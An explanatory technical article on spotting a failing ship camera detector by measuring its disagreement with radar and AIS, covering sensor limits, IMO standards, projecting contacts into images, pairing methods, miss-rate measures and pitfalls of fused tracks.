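# Detecting camera failure at sea from disagreement between camera, radar and AIS

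## Why a ship's camera detector can fail without warning

Ships use several sources at once to track the traffic around them. Radar measures the direction and distance of objects. Ships also use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their own identity, position, course and speed by radio. Some ships carry cameras whose images go to a camera detector, a trained neural network that finds and classifies vessels and other objects. The detector's output may go to an officer on the bridge, an operator ashore, or directly to the software that steers the ship.

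The camera detector, radar and AIS are each a channel, and a contact is any object that at least one channel reports, whether or not the object is real. The channels overlap, so a merchant ship two miles away in daylight should appear in all three. If radar and AIS keep reporting ships and the camera detector does not, the detector may be degraded or operating in conditions it was not designed for. This disagreement is often the only sign that the detector is failing.

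### What the three channels report

A camera delivers many images a second. For each image, the detector lists the objects it detects, with a box around each, a label such as "sailing boat", and a confidence score. It leaves out detections below a minimum score. An image shows an object's direction accurately but its distance poorly, because a small boat nearby and a large one far away can fill the same number of pixels. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) rates the visible-light camera as a medium-range sensor that rain, snow, haze, low light and glare all degrade. Thermal cameras, which record emitted heat, work in darkness, but heavy rain and hot backgrounds make them less effective.

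Marine radar sends out microwave pulses from a rotating antenna and times the echoes. Each turn refreshes the picture. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, required at least twelve updates a minute in its *Performance Standards for Navigational Radar* (1971). Software joins the echoes from successive turns into a track, which is a contact followed over time, with an estimated position and velocity.

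Ships use two radar bands. Liu and colleagues report that X-band radar (8–12 GHz) can separate objects 1–15 m apart in distance and 0.5–1° apart in bearing. S-band (2–4 GHz) is coarser, at 10–30 m and 1–2.3°, but more robust in bad weather. One degree is about 160 m at five nautical miles, so two vessels side by side at that distance can merge into one echo. Echoes from waves (sea clutter) can hide a small boat. Liu and colleagues' table lists losses from rain and snow, but fog barely weakens X-band's 3 cm waves, so their statement that X-band radar will fail in poor visibility is too strong.

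An AIS transponder on the other ship takes its position from satellite navigation, accurate to around 10 m, and broadcasts it by VHF radio. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Types Of Automatic Identification Systems*, equipment of Class A, which meets IMO's carriage rules, sends a position every 2 to 10 seconds under way, depending on speed and changes of course, and at least every three minutes at anchor. It also sends identity and voyage details every six minutes. Class B equipment transmits positions less often and at lower power. A ship at 20 knots covers about 100 m in ten seconds, so even when AIS is working properly, its position lags slightly behind the radar echo.

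Regulation V/19 of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume.) Many yachts and fishing boats fall below these limits and may show up on camera and radar but not on AIS. An amendment in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) keeps the same limits but lets ships fit a newer radio system, the VHF data exchange system, instead of AIS. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object by July 2027. Ships must keep the equipment running, with a narrow exception for international rules that protect navigational information, but some switch it off. Liu and colleagues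 list disabled transponders and false signals among the weaknesses of AIS.

### Images that keep arriving

A camera detector can miss most of the objects it would normally detect even when every image arrives on time and at full size and the camera's temperature, voltage and frame rate are normal. A timer can raise the alarm when data stop arriving, as they do when a radar antenna stops turning or a camera loses power, but it can't detect this failure because the images keep coming.

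Haze is the easiest case to write down. Liu and colleagues give the standard model of a hazy image:

$$g(x) = f(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x))$$

Here $f$ is the clear scene at pixel $x$, $g$ is the recorded image, $A$ is the brightness of the haze, and $t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of light that gets through. A hull and the patch of sea just beside it are at the same distance, so $A$ cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the difference in brightness is $t$ times what it would be in clear air. At $t = 0.1$, a hull that stood out from the water by 30% of full brightness stands out by 3%, which leaves the detector very little contrast even though the camera is working correctly.

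A film of dried salt on the lens should reduce contrast much as haze does, except that it affects near and far vessels equally, whereas haze thickens with distance. Glare from a low sun removes all contrast where it saturates the pixels, but may leave the rest of the image unaffected.

A detector can also fail when the image is perfect. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the inputs that mislead a network in operation. Besides sensor defects and changes in weather or light, these include objects outside the categories the network knows, such as a dog on the road when no training category covered dogs, and familiar objects that look unfamiliar, such as an overturned truck. A maritime equivalent of the truck might be a heavy-lift ship with its deck awash and an oil platform on top. According to the paper, neither cleaning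 up the image nor adding a backup sensor solves the overturned-truck problem. A second camera feeding the same network would presumably miss the same ship.

The survey also lists poor model maintenance among the threats that arise during development, before the system is running. A bad software update fits this category. A retrained network or a higher minimum score can suddenly reduce detections of one type of vessel, even though the update installs without errors. The survey's examples come largely from cars, drones and robots. The same kinds of failure can occur on ships, but the examples don't show how often.

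The detector's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is failing. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can be wrong with high confidence. A missed ship is worse, because the detector scores only its detections and so gives no score for a ship it misses.

The detector gives the bridge a short or empty list of vessels, and an empty list is also the correct output when no vessel is in view. Suppose, for illustration, that one other vessel is in view 5% of the time, and that a healthy detector misses it in 10% of those images and never reports anything that isn't there. Its list is then empty 95.5% of the time, while a completely blind detector's list is always empty. Because traffic varies from day to day, this difference is hard to notice from the list alone. Radar and AIS show, imperfectly, when a vessel was there, which makes it possible to compare the healthy detector's miss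 rate of 10% with the blind detector's 100%.

### Runtime monitors, design limits and disagreement

A runtime monitor watches another system in operation, checks whether it has breached a safety condition, and triggers a corrective action. Ferreira and colleagues call this a safety monitor, and they distinguish monitors inside the network from external ones that work independently of it. External monitors may examine the network's input, internal activity or output. Comparing the detector's list with radar and AIS is an external check on the output.

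Much of the research on monitoring neural networks aims to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that this is the right target, because some unusual images are harmless and some ordinary ones lead to errors. They would judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong outputs. Cross-checking the camera against radar and AIS looks for wrong outputs directly, but it relies on two channels that can also be wrong.

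The quantity to watch is the disagreement rate, which covers two rates counted over a stated period. The camera miss rate is the share of radar and AIS contacts that the camera detector fails to report, counting only contacts that a healthy detector should report. The camera-only rate is the share of camera detections that neither radar nor AIS supports. Both rates are above zero even when the system is healthy. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote, the leading detector on COCO, a standard test collection of everyday photographs, scored around 63% for mean average precision, a single measure that penalises missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The warning sign is therefore a rise above the baseline, which is the disagreement rate of a healthy system in the same conditions.

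The MASS Code, IMO's non-mandatory safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, adopted in May 2026, defines the Operational Design Domain (ODD) as "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". Each system or function, such as the camera detector, has its own ODD, which covers internal events like a failing component as well as weather and geography. Salt on the lens can therefore put a detector outside its ODD on a clear day.

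The Operational Envelope (OE) describes the conditions in which the ship as a whole can operate safely, including foreseeable degraded states. A camera detector may leave its Operational Design Domain (ODD) at dusk while the ship stays within its OE by relying on radar and a human look-out. Under the Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. Measuring how often the camera disagrees with radar and AIS is one possible way to do this.

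### Five ships and two detections

A small cargo ship might be heading west towards a port in the evening, after a day of spray, with the sun low over the bow. Its forward camera covers 60° to each side. Radar and AIS both show the same five ships.

| Ship | Distance (nautical miles) | Bearing from the bow | Camera detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ferry | 1.2 | 40° left | reports it |
| B, coaster | 2.0 | 50° right | reports it |
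| C, tanker | 2.5 | 5° right | nothing |
| D, trawler | 1.5 | 10° left | nothing |
| E, container ship | 7.0 | 6° right | nothing |

The camera's frame rate is steady and its diagnostics show no fault. Several explanations fit:

- All three missing ships lie within 10° of the bow, which is where the sun is. Glare would account for them, and the trouble would end at sunset or at the next turn.
- Salt on the middle of the lens would give the same pattern and would still be there after dark.
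- E may be too far away for this detector on any evening, and C may be hiding part of it. Then E should not count against the camera, and the misses are two out of four, not three out of five.
- D has its fishing gear swung out on both sides, and the training images may have contained few trawlers in that state.
- A software update last week may have raised the minimum score, so that the network still finds C and D and then discards them.
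- The camera mount may have shifted by a few degrees. In that case the two detections may not belong to A and B at all, and the table itself is wrong.
- Radar and AIS may be at fault for one of the ships, say because D is broadcasting a false position and the tracking software has paired it with an echo from the waves. That needs two errors to coincide, which is uncommon but possible.

Some of these require cleaning with a wet cloth, some require contacting the manufacturer, and one requires no action. A single count of two against five is not enough to tell which one applies.

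### Older cross-checks on the bridge

Deck officers have long compared what they see with what the radar shows. An officer who sees a ship's lights but finds no echo adjusts the radar, and one who finds an echo but sees nothing on that bearing has reason to check with binoculars. This practice has a legal basis in the 1972 collision regulations, which require a look-out by sight and hearing as well as by every other available means.

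IMO's 1971 radar standard required a means of detecting, while the radar was in use, a significant drop in performance relative to a calibration made at installation. This suits radar because it emits its own pulse, and a built-in device can test the transmitter and receiver against known values. A camera detector has no equivalent check because nobody on board has the correct answer for each new image.

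The closest precedent for comparing channels is IMO resolution MSC.252(83), *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007). An integrated navigation system combines tasks such as route monitoring and collision avoidance on shared displays, and the resolution requires it to check its data for validity, plausibility ("plausible magnitudes of values") and integrity. An empty detection list would most likely pass the first two checks, since it can be correctly formed and zero is a plausible number of ships. The system should verify integrity by comparing data "derived independently from at least two sensors and/or sources", where the ship has them.

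The system should also issue a warning "if integrity verification is not possible or failed", and in either case the data should not be used for automatic control. The words "not possible" are a problem for a camera detector, because a ship alone in mid-ocean has no radar or AIS contacts to compare with its camera. A literal reading would keep the warning on for much of a crossing. Where one station shows targets from both radar and AIS, IMO also wants the system to offer association, the process of deciding which reports belong to the same object. One stated purpose of association is "mutual monitoring".

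IMO's *Amendments to the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2018) dealt mostly with safety messages and left these integrity rules unchanged. For satellite navigation, IMO's *Resolution MSC.401(95)* (2015) provides for integrity monitoring both within each position source and by comparing independent sources. Within a single satellite receiver, four satellites give a position, a fifth allows the receiver to detect an inconsistency, and a sixth allows it to identify the bad signal. With camera, radar and AIS, too, detecting a fault takes less redundancy than locating it.

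Traffic is harder to cross-check than position. Subtraction gives the difference between two positions or two headings, but the number of vessels around a ship is unknown, and each channel can miss some of them even when it is working properly.

MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) reported on 24 August that SEA.AI, which makes camera detectors for ships, and the bridge-equipment maker Anschütz had agreed to build SEA.AI's detector into a navigation suite alongside radar, electronic charts and AIS. Design and validation work was just beginning. The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* describes a 2023 field trial in the German Bight, in which an earlier SEA.AI product highlighted possible objects and allowed cross-checking with radar and AIS. Waves, rain and spray could hide the lamp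 on a man-overboard signal or leave it visible for only a split second.

Camera detectors are sold to pick up what radar and AIS miss, such as floating debris, a buoy adrift from its charted position, or a person in the water. This complicates checking the camera against radar and AIS, because a detection that neither supports may be false or may be a real object of the kind the camera was bought to find.

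## Measuring disagreement between camera, radar and AIS

To count a disagreement, a program has to compare a detection box in an image with a radar echo from a second or two ago and an AIS position that may be ten seconds old. It aligns the clocks, moves every report to the moment of the image, and projects the radar and AIS positions into the picture. Then it marks the contacts that a healthy detector should report, pairs contacts with detections, and counts those left unpaired. A mistake in any of the earlier steps looks like a failing camera in the final count, so most of the design effort should go into those steps.

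### One clock and one moment

The channels often run on separate clocks, and the clocks drift. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection* (2026) describes a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) at a marina in Cyprus that had no common time signal. The researchers picked out by hand moments that they could recognise both in a sensor's data and in satellite-navigation time, and stretched each sensor's clock linearly between them:

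$$t_g = a\,t_s + b$$

Here $t_s$ is the sensor's own time, $t_g$ is satellite time, and $a$ and $b$ change from one pair of anchor moments to the next. A ship can stamp its data with satellite time as they arrive, but video takes time to encode and transmit, so the stamp should record when the camera took the image. Gülsoylu, Koch and colleagues (2023) used public webcams on the Elbe and found that stream delays put the predicted positions well ahead of the vessels (*Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications*).

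A clock error does the most harm while the ship carrying the camera is turning. If the ship turns at 1° per second, half a second of error shifts every contact by half a degree. In an image 1920 pixels wide that covers 60°, or 32 pixels per degree, that shift is 16 pixels.

Old AIS reports cause larger errors. A boat crossing the view at 12 knots moves about 62 m in 10 seconds. At a distance of 1 km, this is 3.5°, or about 113 pixels, while a 10 m boat is only 18 pixels wide. A program that used the last AIS position without correcting for this movement would search about six boat lengths from the boat and record a miss.

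Dead reckoning can bring an AIS report up to the time of the image by moving the reported position along the reported course at the reported speed. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shipboard system that does something similar with camera, radar and AIS. It samples one video frame per second and predicts all the other data to that frame's timestamp. Dead reckoning becomes inaccurate when the other ship turns. At 12 knots and a turn of 1° per second, the ship is about 5 m off the predicted line after 10 seconds and nearly 50 m off after 30 seconds, so the program should ignore AIS reports older than a set limit.

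### From positions to pixels

The program works out the true bearing of each radar or AIS contact from the camera and subtracts the ship's heading, which leaves the bearing $\beta$ relative to the bow. If the camera points straight ahead and its image is $W$ pixels wide with a horizontal view of $\theta$, the contact belongs in column

$$u = \frac{W}{2} + f\tan\beta, \qquad f = \frac{W}{2\tan(\theta/2)}$$

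For the 1920-pixel, 60° camera, $f$ is 1,663 pixels, and a contact 20° to starboard falls in column 1,565. Using the round figure of 32 pixels per degree would put it in column 1,600, about a degree out. That figure is accurate enough for judging sizes but not for placing contacts.

The subtraction needs heading, the direction the bow points, because the camera turns with the hull. A ship making 10 knots across a 1-knot current may point nearly 6° away from its direction of travel, and using its course over ground would then misplace every contact by more than 160 pixels. Liu and colleagues use the term "course over ground" in the NavEYE equations, but they take the value from a gyrocompass, which measures heading.

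An AIS position is the position of the other ship's antenna. On a 300 m ship the antenna may be 120 m aft of the middle, which adds another 3.4° to the difference in bearing when the ship is seen from the side at 2 km. AIS also broadcasts the distances from the antenna to the bow, stern and sides. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (Holst, Gülsoylu and Frintrop, 2025) uses these distances to draw the outline of the hull on the water and project its four corners into the image. With a full camera model, the projected landmarks were off by 12 pixels on average, compared with about 60 pixels for the simpler method of treating the scene as a flat plane. The camera stood on a river bank, so these errors don't include the effects of a ship's roll and pitch.

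The image row of a vessel's waterline gives a rough distance to the vessel. If the camera is $h$ metres above the water, a waterline at distance $D$ lies about $fh/D$ pixels below the horizon. At NavEYE's camera height of 12.5 m, and with the $f$ above, that is 21 pixels at 1 km and 10 at 2 km. If the ship carrying the camera pitches by about a third of a degree, the image also moves by about 10 pixels. The row therefore gives little information about distance beyond the first kilometre unless the program measures the ship's motion or finds the horizon in each frame.

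### Which contacts the camera detector should report

A ship behind an island can appear on AIS but not in the image, and counting it as a camera miss would be wrong. Larsen and Mathiassen (2026), in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, measured the effect of a similar error when tracking vessels with radar and lidar from an uncrewed boat. The lidar scanned ten times a second but worked reliably only to 50 m, while the slower radar reached 1.6 km. When their tracker assumed the same chance of detection everywhere, it treated each empty lidar scan as evidence against distant ships that only the radar could detect. It scored 42.0 out of 100 on HOTA, a measure of tracking accuracy, compared with 74.3 for the radar alone. When they set the chance of detection to zero outside each sensor's coverage, the score rose to 80.1.

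The expected-visible test applies the same idea to the camera. A radar or AIS contact passes if

- its predicted width in the image reaches the smallest size at which the detector is reliable;
- it lies inside the field of view, with a margin for heading error, and clear of the ship's own masts and cranes;
- no nearer contact or charted land covers most of it;
- there is enough light for this type of camera, judging by the clock and the position of the sun.

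Size is usually the condition that excludes most contacts. A 10 m boat at 2 km spans 0.29°, about 9 pixels at 32 pixels per degree. If the detector needs 16 pixels, the boat must span half a degree, which happens at

$$D = \frac{10\ \text{m}}{\tan 0.5^\circ} \approx 1{,}150\ \text{m}$$

The check should therefore hold the detector to this boat only within about 1.15 km. At a closing speed of 20 knots, the boat covers that distance in under two minutes. (The lens formula refines the figure to 1.04 km in the middle of the image and 1.39 km at the edges, where a degree takes up more pixels.)

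The 16-pixel minimum is an assumption for the example. A designer would measure the real minimum from recordings in good conditions, by plotting the share of vessels detected against their width in pixels. This minimum depends heavily on the training images. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset collected from a ship over three months, in which 34.84% of the 381,378 labelled ships are no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. In SeaShips(7000), an older public dataset, the share is 0.16%, so a detector trained on it gets almost no examples of distant vessels.

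Many detectors shrink the image before processing it. If the image is reduced from 1920 to 640 pixels wide, a boat spans a third as many pixels. A network that needs a boat to span 16 pixels at its input would then detect the 10 m boat reliably only within about 380 m.

Larger ships need their heading as well as their size. A ship of length $L$ and beam $B$ has an apparent width of roughly

$$S = L\,|\sin\varphi| + B\,|\cos\varphi|$$

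where $\varphi$ is the angle between its heading and the line of sight. A cargo ship 100 m long and 16 m wide reaches 16 pixels at 11 km when seen from the side and at 1.8 km when it is coming straight towards the camera. Radar gives no reliable dimensions for a contact without AIS, so the cautious choice is to assume a small boat and test the camera only at short range.

In the earlier example of five ships, the detector reported a ferry and a coaster but not a tanker, a trawler or a container ship. The forward camera covered 120°, so if its image is also 1920 pixels wide, it has only 16 pixels per degree. A 30 m trawler at 1.5 nautical miles is then at most 10 pixels wide, too small to count as a miss. The container ship at 7 nautical miles would be about 3 pixels wide if it were approaching bow-on, and the tanker may be blocking the camera's view of it. Excluding these two ships leaves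 the ferry, the coaster and the tanker, and reduces the misses from three out of five to one out of three.

Every condition in the expected-visible test has to come from something other than the camera. Suppose the program judged the light from the brightness and contrast of the image. A salted lens would then look like dusk, the program would stop counting undetected ships as misses, and the miss rate would stay low even as the detector failed. Some modern trackers carry the same risk. *Maritime object tracking from a commercial vessel* (2025), a study by the research institute SINTEF and the equipment maker Kongsberg, tracked objects with two radars and 12 cameras on a working ship, and gave each object a separate visibility state for each type of sensor. This lets the tracker keep a ship that the cameras cannot detect. But if the tracker updates the camera state from the cameras' own misses,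 that state can't serve as the expected-visible test, because a failing camera would cause the tracker to mark ships as invisible and so remove them from the count.

A yes-or-no test is crude near the size limit. The alternative is to give each contact $i$ a probability $p_i$ that a healthy detector reports it, as Larsen and Mathiassen do for their sensors, and to compare the number of misses with the expected number, $\sum (1-p_i)$. This uses contacts of 12 or 14 pixels that a hard limit would discard, but it requires measured probabilities.

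### Pairing detections with contacts

Association starts with a distance between each camera detection $i$ and each contact $j$:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{(z_i - \hat z_j)^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} (z_i - \hat z_j)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance, $d_{ij} = \sqrt{(z_i - \hat z_j)^\top S^{-1} (z_i - \hat z_j)}$, measures how far a camera detection differs from a radar or AIS target. The vector $z_i$ holds what the camera measured, such as bearing and perhaps distance to the object, $\hat z_j$ holds the values predicted from radar or AIS, and $S$ is the expected covariance matrix of their difference. The formula divides each difference by its usual error, which makes degrees and metres comparable. With bearing alone, it reduces to $|\beta_i - \beta_j|/\sigma$, the difference in bearing in standard deviations.

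Gating then rules out any pair whose distance exceeds a limit, often 3. The same limit rejects more true pairs when more quantities go into the distance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a limit of 3 accepts 99.7% of true pairs with one quantity, 98.9% with two and 93.9% with four. Each rejected true pair adds a false miss and a false camera-only detection, so a tight gate raises both rates even when the camera is working properly. A loose gate can hide real misses, because it can match a detection of one ship to a neighbouring ship that the detector missed.

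Several pairs may fall within the gate, and the program must choose among them without matching one detection to two contacts. Suppose radar puts two ships at 10.0° and 11.5°, the camera reports vessels at 11.0° and 12.6°, the standard deviation is 0.5° and the gate is therefore 1.5°. If the program matches the closest pair first, it joins 11.5° with 11.0°. The remaining ship and detection are 2.6° apart, outside the gate, so the program records one miss and one camera-only detection. The Hungarian algorithm instead selects the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch, joining 10.0° with 11.0° and 11.5° with 12.6°. The only remaining disagreement is that both detections lie about a degree too far right, which a slightly shifted camera mount would produce.

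The program should pair the camera detections with all radar and AIS contacts, including those that fail the expected-visible test, and apply that test only at the counting step. A good detector sometimes reports a ship smaller than the test's minimum size. If that ship were left out of the contacts being paired, its detection would look unsupported.

### The rates and two further measures

Let $V_t$ be the set of expected-visible contacts in frame $t$, and let $a_{i,t}$ be 1 if contact $i$ has a paired detection and 0 if it does not. Over a window of frames, the camera miss rate is

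$$M = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{i \in V_t} (1 - a_{i,t})}{\sum_t |V_t|}$$

Let $K_t$ be the set of camera detections in frame $t$, and let $b_{k,t}$ be 1 if detection $k$ has a paired radar or AIS contact. The camera-only rate is

$$C = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{k \in K_t} (1 - b_{k,t})}{\sum_t |K_t|}$$

If $V_t$ is empty for the whole window, $M$ is undefined, and the program should report that there is no evidence, because a zero would suggest that the camera is working.

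The pairs that do match carry information too. Class mismatch is the share of matched pairs, among those where both sides give a usable type, in which the types conflict:

$$X = \frac{\text{matched pairs with conflicting types}}{\text{matched pairs with a type on both sides}}$$

The bearing residual is the average difference in bearing over the $n$ matched pairs in the window:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum (\beta_{\text{camera}} - \beta_{\text{reference}})$$

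| Measure | Camera faults that raise it | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera miss rate | dirty lens, haze, glare, a higher minimum score, unfamiliar vessels | false radar echoes, wrong AIS positions, failed pairing |
| Camera-only rate | false detections of waves, reflections or clouds | small craft and debris, radar or AIS outage, failed pairing |
| Class mismatch | a bad software update, blurred images | wrong ship type entered in AIS, swapped pairs |
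| Bearing residual | shifted mount, wrong lens settings, video delay | heading error, old AIS positions |

Class mismatch is usable only at close range. Liang and colleagues labelled every vessel in WUTDet simply as "ship", partly because many are small and show too little detail to tell their type. Even a large vessel may have no matching category. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) compares the type a camera assigns to a vessel with how vessels of that type move in AIS tracks from 13,174 ships, to detect uncrewed craft disguised as fishing or pleasure boats. Its AIS data include a category for tugs, pilot boats and other service vessels, but its camera images have no such class, so the detector can never assign it. A check that compared camera and AIS classes for these vessels would find many mismatches in any busy harbour. It should skip them, much as that system returns no result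 when it lacks a class.

A working camera's bearings can differ very little from AIS bearings. *Vessel bearing estimation using visible and thermal imaging* reports a root-mean-square difference of 0.17°, or about 5 pixels at 32 pixels per degree. That figure comes from a track smoothed using later measurements as well as earlier ones. A live system can't do this, so bearing differences on a ship should scatter more.

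The residual covers only pairs that pass the gate. If the mount shifts by 2° and the gate is 1.5°, hardly any true pairs pass, and both the miss rate and the camera-only rate rise towards 100% even though the detector is finding every ship. When that happens, the program can shift all the predicted bearings by the same trial angle and check whether the matches return.

### Frames, contacts and encounters

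The formulas above count frames. If the detector misses a ferry in 60 of the 600 frames where it is in view, and a fishing boat in all 60 of its frames, the miss rate is 120 out of 660, or 18%. The ferry dominates this rate because it was in view longer. One can instead count each contact once and call it missed if the detector reported it in fewer than half of its frames. One can also count encounters, which are unbroken periods in which a contact is expected-visible. A ferry that passes behind an island and reappears counts as two encounters.

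| Counted by | Missed | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 120 | 660 | 18% |
| Contact | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Encounter | 1 | 3 | 33% |

Counting by frame responds fastest, and it is the only one of the three methods that provides much data when a single ship is in view. However, it greatly overstates the amount of evidence. If the detector misses a dark hull against a dark shore in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, because almost nothing in the image has changed. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example from road traffic. A tracker puts the probability that a car exists at 99.9%, and the detector, which normally misses 5% of the time, then misses the car three times in a row. The probability that the car exists would fall to 11% if the misses were independent, but only to 87.5% if misses tend to persist.

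How strongly the misses persist depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for the perception systems of automated cars, treats errors caused by falling rain or snow as independent of each other, but not errors caused by the way another car's surface reflects light, because that surface stays the same throughout. At sea, spray on the lens may come and go, while a low sun or an unfamiliar hull lasts for the whole encounter.

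A standard formula from survey statistics shows the size of the effect. If $n$ frames of one contact have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. Ten minutes at one frame per second gives 600 frames. With $\rho = 0.1$ they are worth about 10, and with $\rho = 0.5$ about 2. Sampling the video faster hardly helps, whereas a second ship on a different bearing does.

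The length of a gap in detection also matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that how long detection was lost affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. Scattered misses were often harmless. A ship has more time to react than a car, but the same reasoning applies. It supports computing the rates by frame for a quick first indication, relying on a tally by encounter as evidence, and recording the longest gap in each encounter.

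### How accurately current systems match

NavEYE is the published method most similar to the matching step described here. Liu and colleagues tested it on 135 minutes of recordings from a voyage around Zhoushan in eastern China, with 5,541 hand-checked links between camera boxes and radar or AIS tracks. The system first pairs AIS with radar by position, speed and course, merges the two, and then pairs the merged tracks with the camera's detections by bearing and image row. It reproduced 83.07% of the links, compared with 32.25% using bearing alone and 73.13% using both bearing and image row but taking the nearest neighbour instead of the best overall assignment.

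A failed link matters because it can turn a detected ship into a miss. If the true miss rate is $m$, the matching loses a share $e$ of the ships that the camera did detect, and a share $h$ of the real misses disappears because a neighbour's detection fills the place, the measured rate is

$$M = m(1-h) + (1-m)\,e$$

The table applies this to NavEYE's results for a detector with a true miss rate of 10%, assuming $h = 0$ and, pessimistically, that every failed link leaves the ship unmatched.

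| Water | Links reproduced | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 96.54% | 13% |
| Narrow channel | 74.89% | 33% |
| Port or anchorage | 80.37% | 28% |

On these figures, a ship's miss rate would rise from 13% to 33% when it left the open sea for a narrow channel, even with no fault in the camera. Poor matching also makes the measure less sensitive. With $e = 0.25$ and $h = 0.1$, a true rise of 20 percentage points is measured as 13. Some matching errors change neither rate. If the program swaps the detections of two neighbouring ships, both still count as matched, and only the class mismatch and the bearing residual are affected.

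Pairing AIS with radar adds errors. NavEYE found 79.86% of the true AIS–radar pairs. When a pair is missed, one ship appears as two contacts, and under one-to-one assignment the camera can match only one of them. If a fifth of ships appeared twice, 100 ships would make 120 contacts, and a perfect detector would show a miss rate of 17%. It is safer to compare the camera with radar and with AIS separately and keep a miss rate for each.

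Other systems match about as well. Gülsoylu and colleagues linked 74.76% of vessels to the right AIS message, and 85.06% with cameras that did not pan. Holst and colleagues checked 581 vessels in 500 images by hand and found 70.56% correctly matched, 4.13% matched to the wrong ship and 23.92% without AIS data. Roughly a quarter of the detections in that sample would therefore count as camera-only, though nearly all were real vessels whose AIS data were missing or incomplete. Radar would support many of these detections. The detector missed only three vessels that had AIS data, but the vessels were only 150 to 400 m away, so this result does not show how many a ship's camera would miss at two miles.

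All these figures come from good images. Liu and colleagues say that their recordings lack fog, rain, low visibility and strong backlight. Gülsoylu and colleagues filtered out images with raindrops across the whole lens, darkness or heavy fog. These results describe matching with a healthy camera, as a baseline should, but show little about how well matching works once the camera is degraded.

### Reading the channels before fusion

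Most systems that combine camera, radar and AIS use each channel to fill gaps in the others, so that the navigator sees one clean picture. A check based on this picture will underestimate the disagreement between the channels.

*Asynchronous Trajectory Matching-Based Multimodal Maritime Data Fusion for Vessel Traffic Surveillance* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes software that combines shore-camera video with AIS. When one vessel hides another from the camera, the software discards the detector's boxes in that area and, for vessels already matched to AIS, inserts boxes predicted from the AIS track. This is sensible for following traffic on a river, but the output then contains "camera" tracks that came from AIS, and these will agree with AIS however little the camera detects.

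Using the camera to start or confirm radar tracks hides some of the camera's misses. If radar alone tracks ten ships that the camera is expected to see, and the camera detector misses four, the miss rate is 40%. If the fusion software then drops three of the missed ships as probable wave echoes because the camera did not confirm them, only one of the seven remaining contacts is a miss, and the rate falls to 14%. If the camera is completely blind and the software drops every unconfirmed track, no contacts remain and the miss rate is undefined.

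Correcting positions shrinks the bearing residual in the same way. Holst and colleagues shift each AIS position until it fits the camera's box, which suits their purpose of labelling images. If a ship's tracker took 80% of each contact's bearing from the camera, a 2° slip in the camera mount would produce a residual of only 0.4°.

NavEYE keeps the camera out of its radar and AIS tracks, so ships the camera misses still appear in them. But it merges radar with AIS before comparing them with the camera, and with the paper's error constants, AIS gets more than 99.9% of the weight in the merged position, even at close range. A wrong AIS position, for example from satellite interference, would pass into the merged track almost unchanged, and the camera would appear to have missed a ship where there was none. The radar in the NavEYE trials also ran in manual plotting mode, in which an operator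 chooses the echoes to track. A check against those radar tracks would test the camera only on ships that someone had already noticed.

The program therefore needs the detector's raw list, the radar's own tracks and the decoded AIS messages, each with its original timestamp. Autoferry's *Maritime Sensor Fusion Benchmark Dataset*, recorded from the small ferry milliAmpere in Norway, shows a workable format. Every entry names the sensor and gives the time, the ferry's position and the measurement. The camera measurements are bearings only, with no distances added from radar or lidar. A ship's log would also need the heading, the detector's software version and its minimum score at the time. If a supplier's equipment outputs only fused tracks, the purchase contract has to include access to the separate lists, because they can't be recovered from the fused tracks.

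## Finding which channel is at fault

A program can compare the three raw lists and count how often the camera detector disagrees with radar and AIS, but the count does not show which channel is wrong. If radar tracks an echo a mile ahead and the detector reports nothing there, the detector may have missed a boat or the radar may have tracked a wave. Both cases count as camera misses. Telling these cases apart requires a third source of information or a pattern across many contacts.

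### Patterns and their likely causes

The table lists the usual explanations for each combination of reports, assuming the contact is close enough that a working camera detector should report it. A ghost echo is a radar echo that appears where there is no object, usually because the pulse bounced off the ship's own mast or a large vessel nearby.

| Camera | Radar | AIS | Likely causes | Evidence that would help |
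|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | contact | contact | camera degraded; vessel hidden behind another | where in the image the misses fall, and when they began |
| contact | contact | nothing | small craft without AIS; AIS switched off; failed AIS receiver | size of the vessel; whether other ships vanished from AIS too |
| nothing | contact | nothing | clutter from waves or rain; ghost echo; small craft that the camera missed | whether the echo lasts and moves like a vessel |
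| contact | nothing | nothing | debris, a person or a small boat; false detection | whether the detection lasts over many images |
| contact | nothing | contact | radar badly adjusted, or blocked by a mast | whether radar loses other ships on the same bearing |
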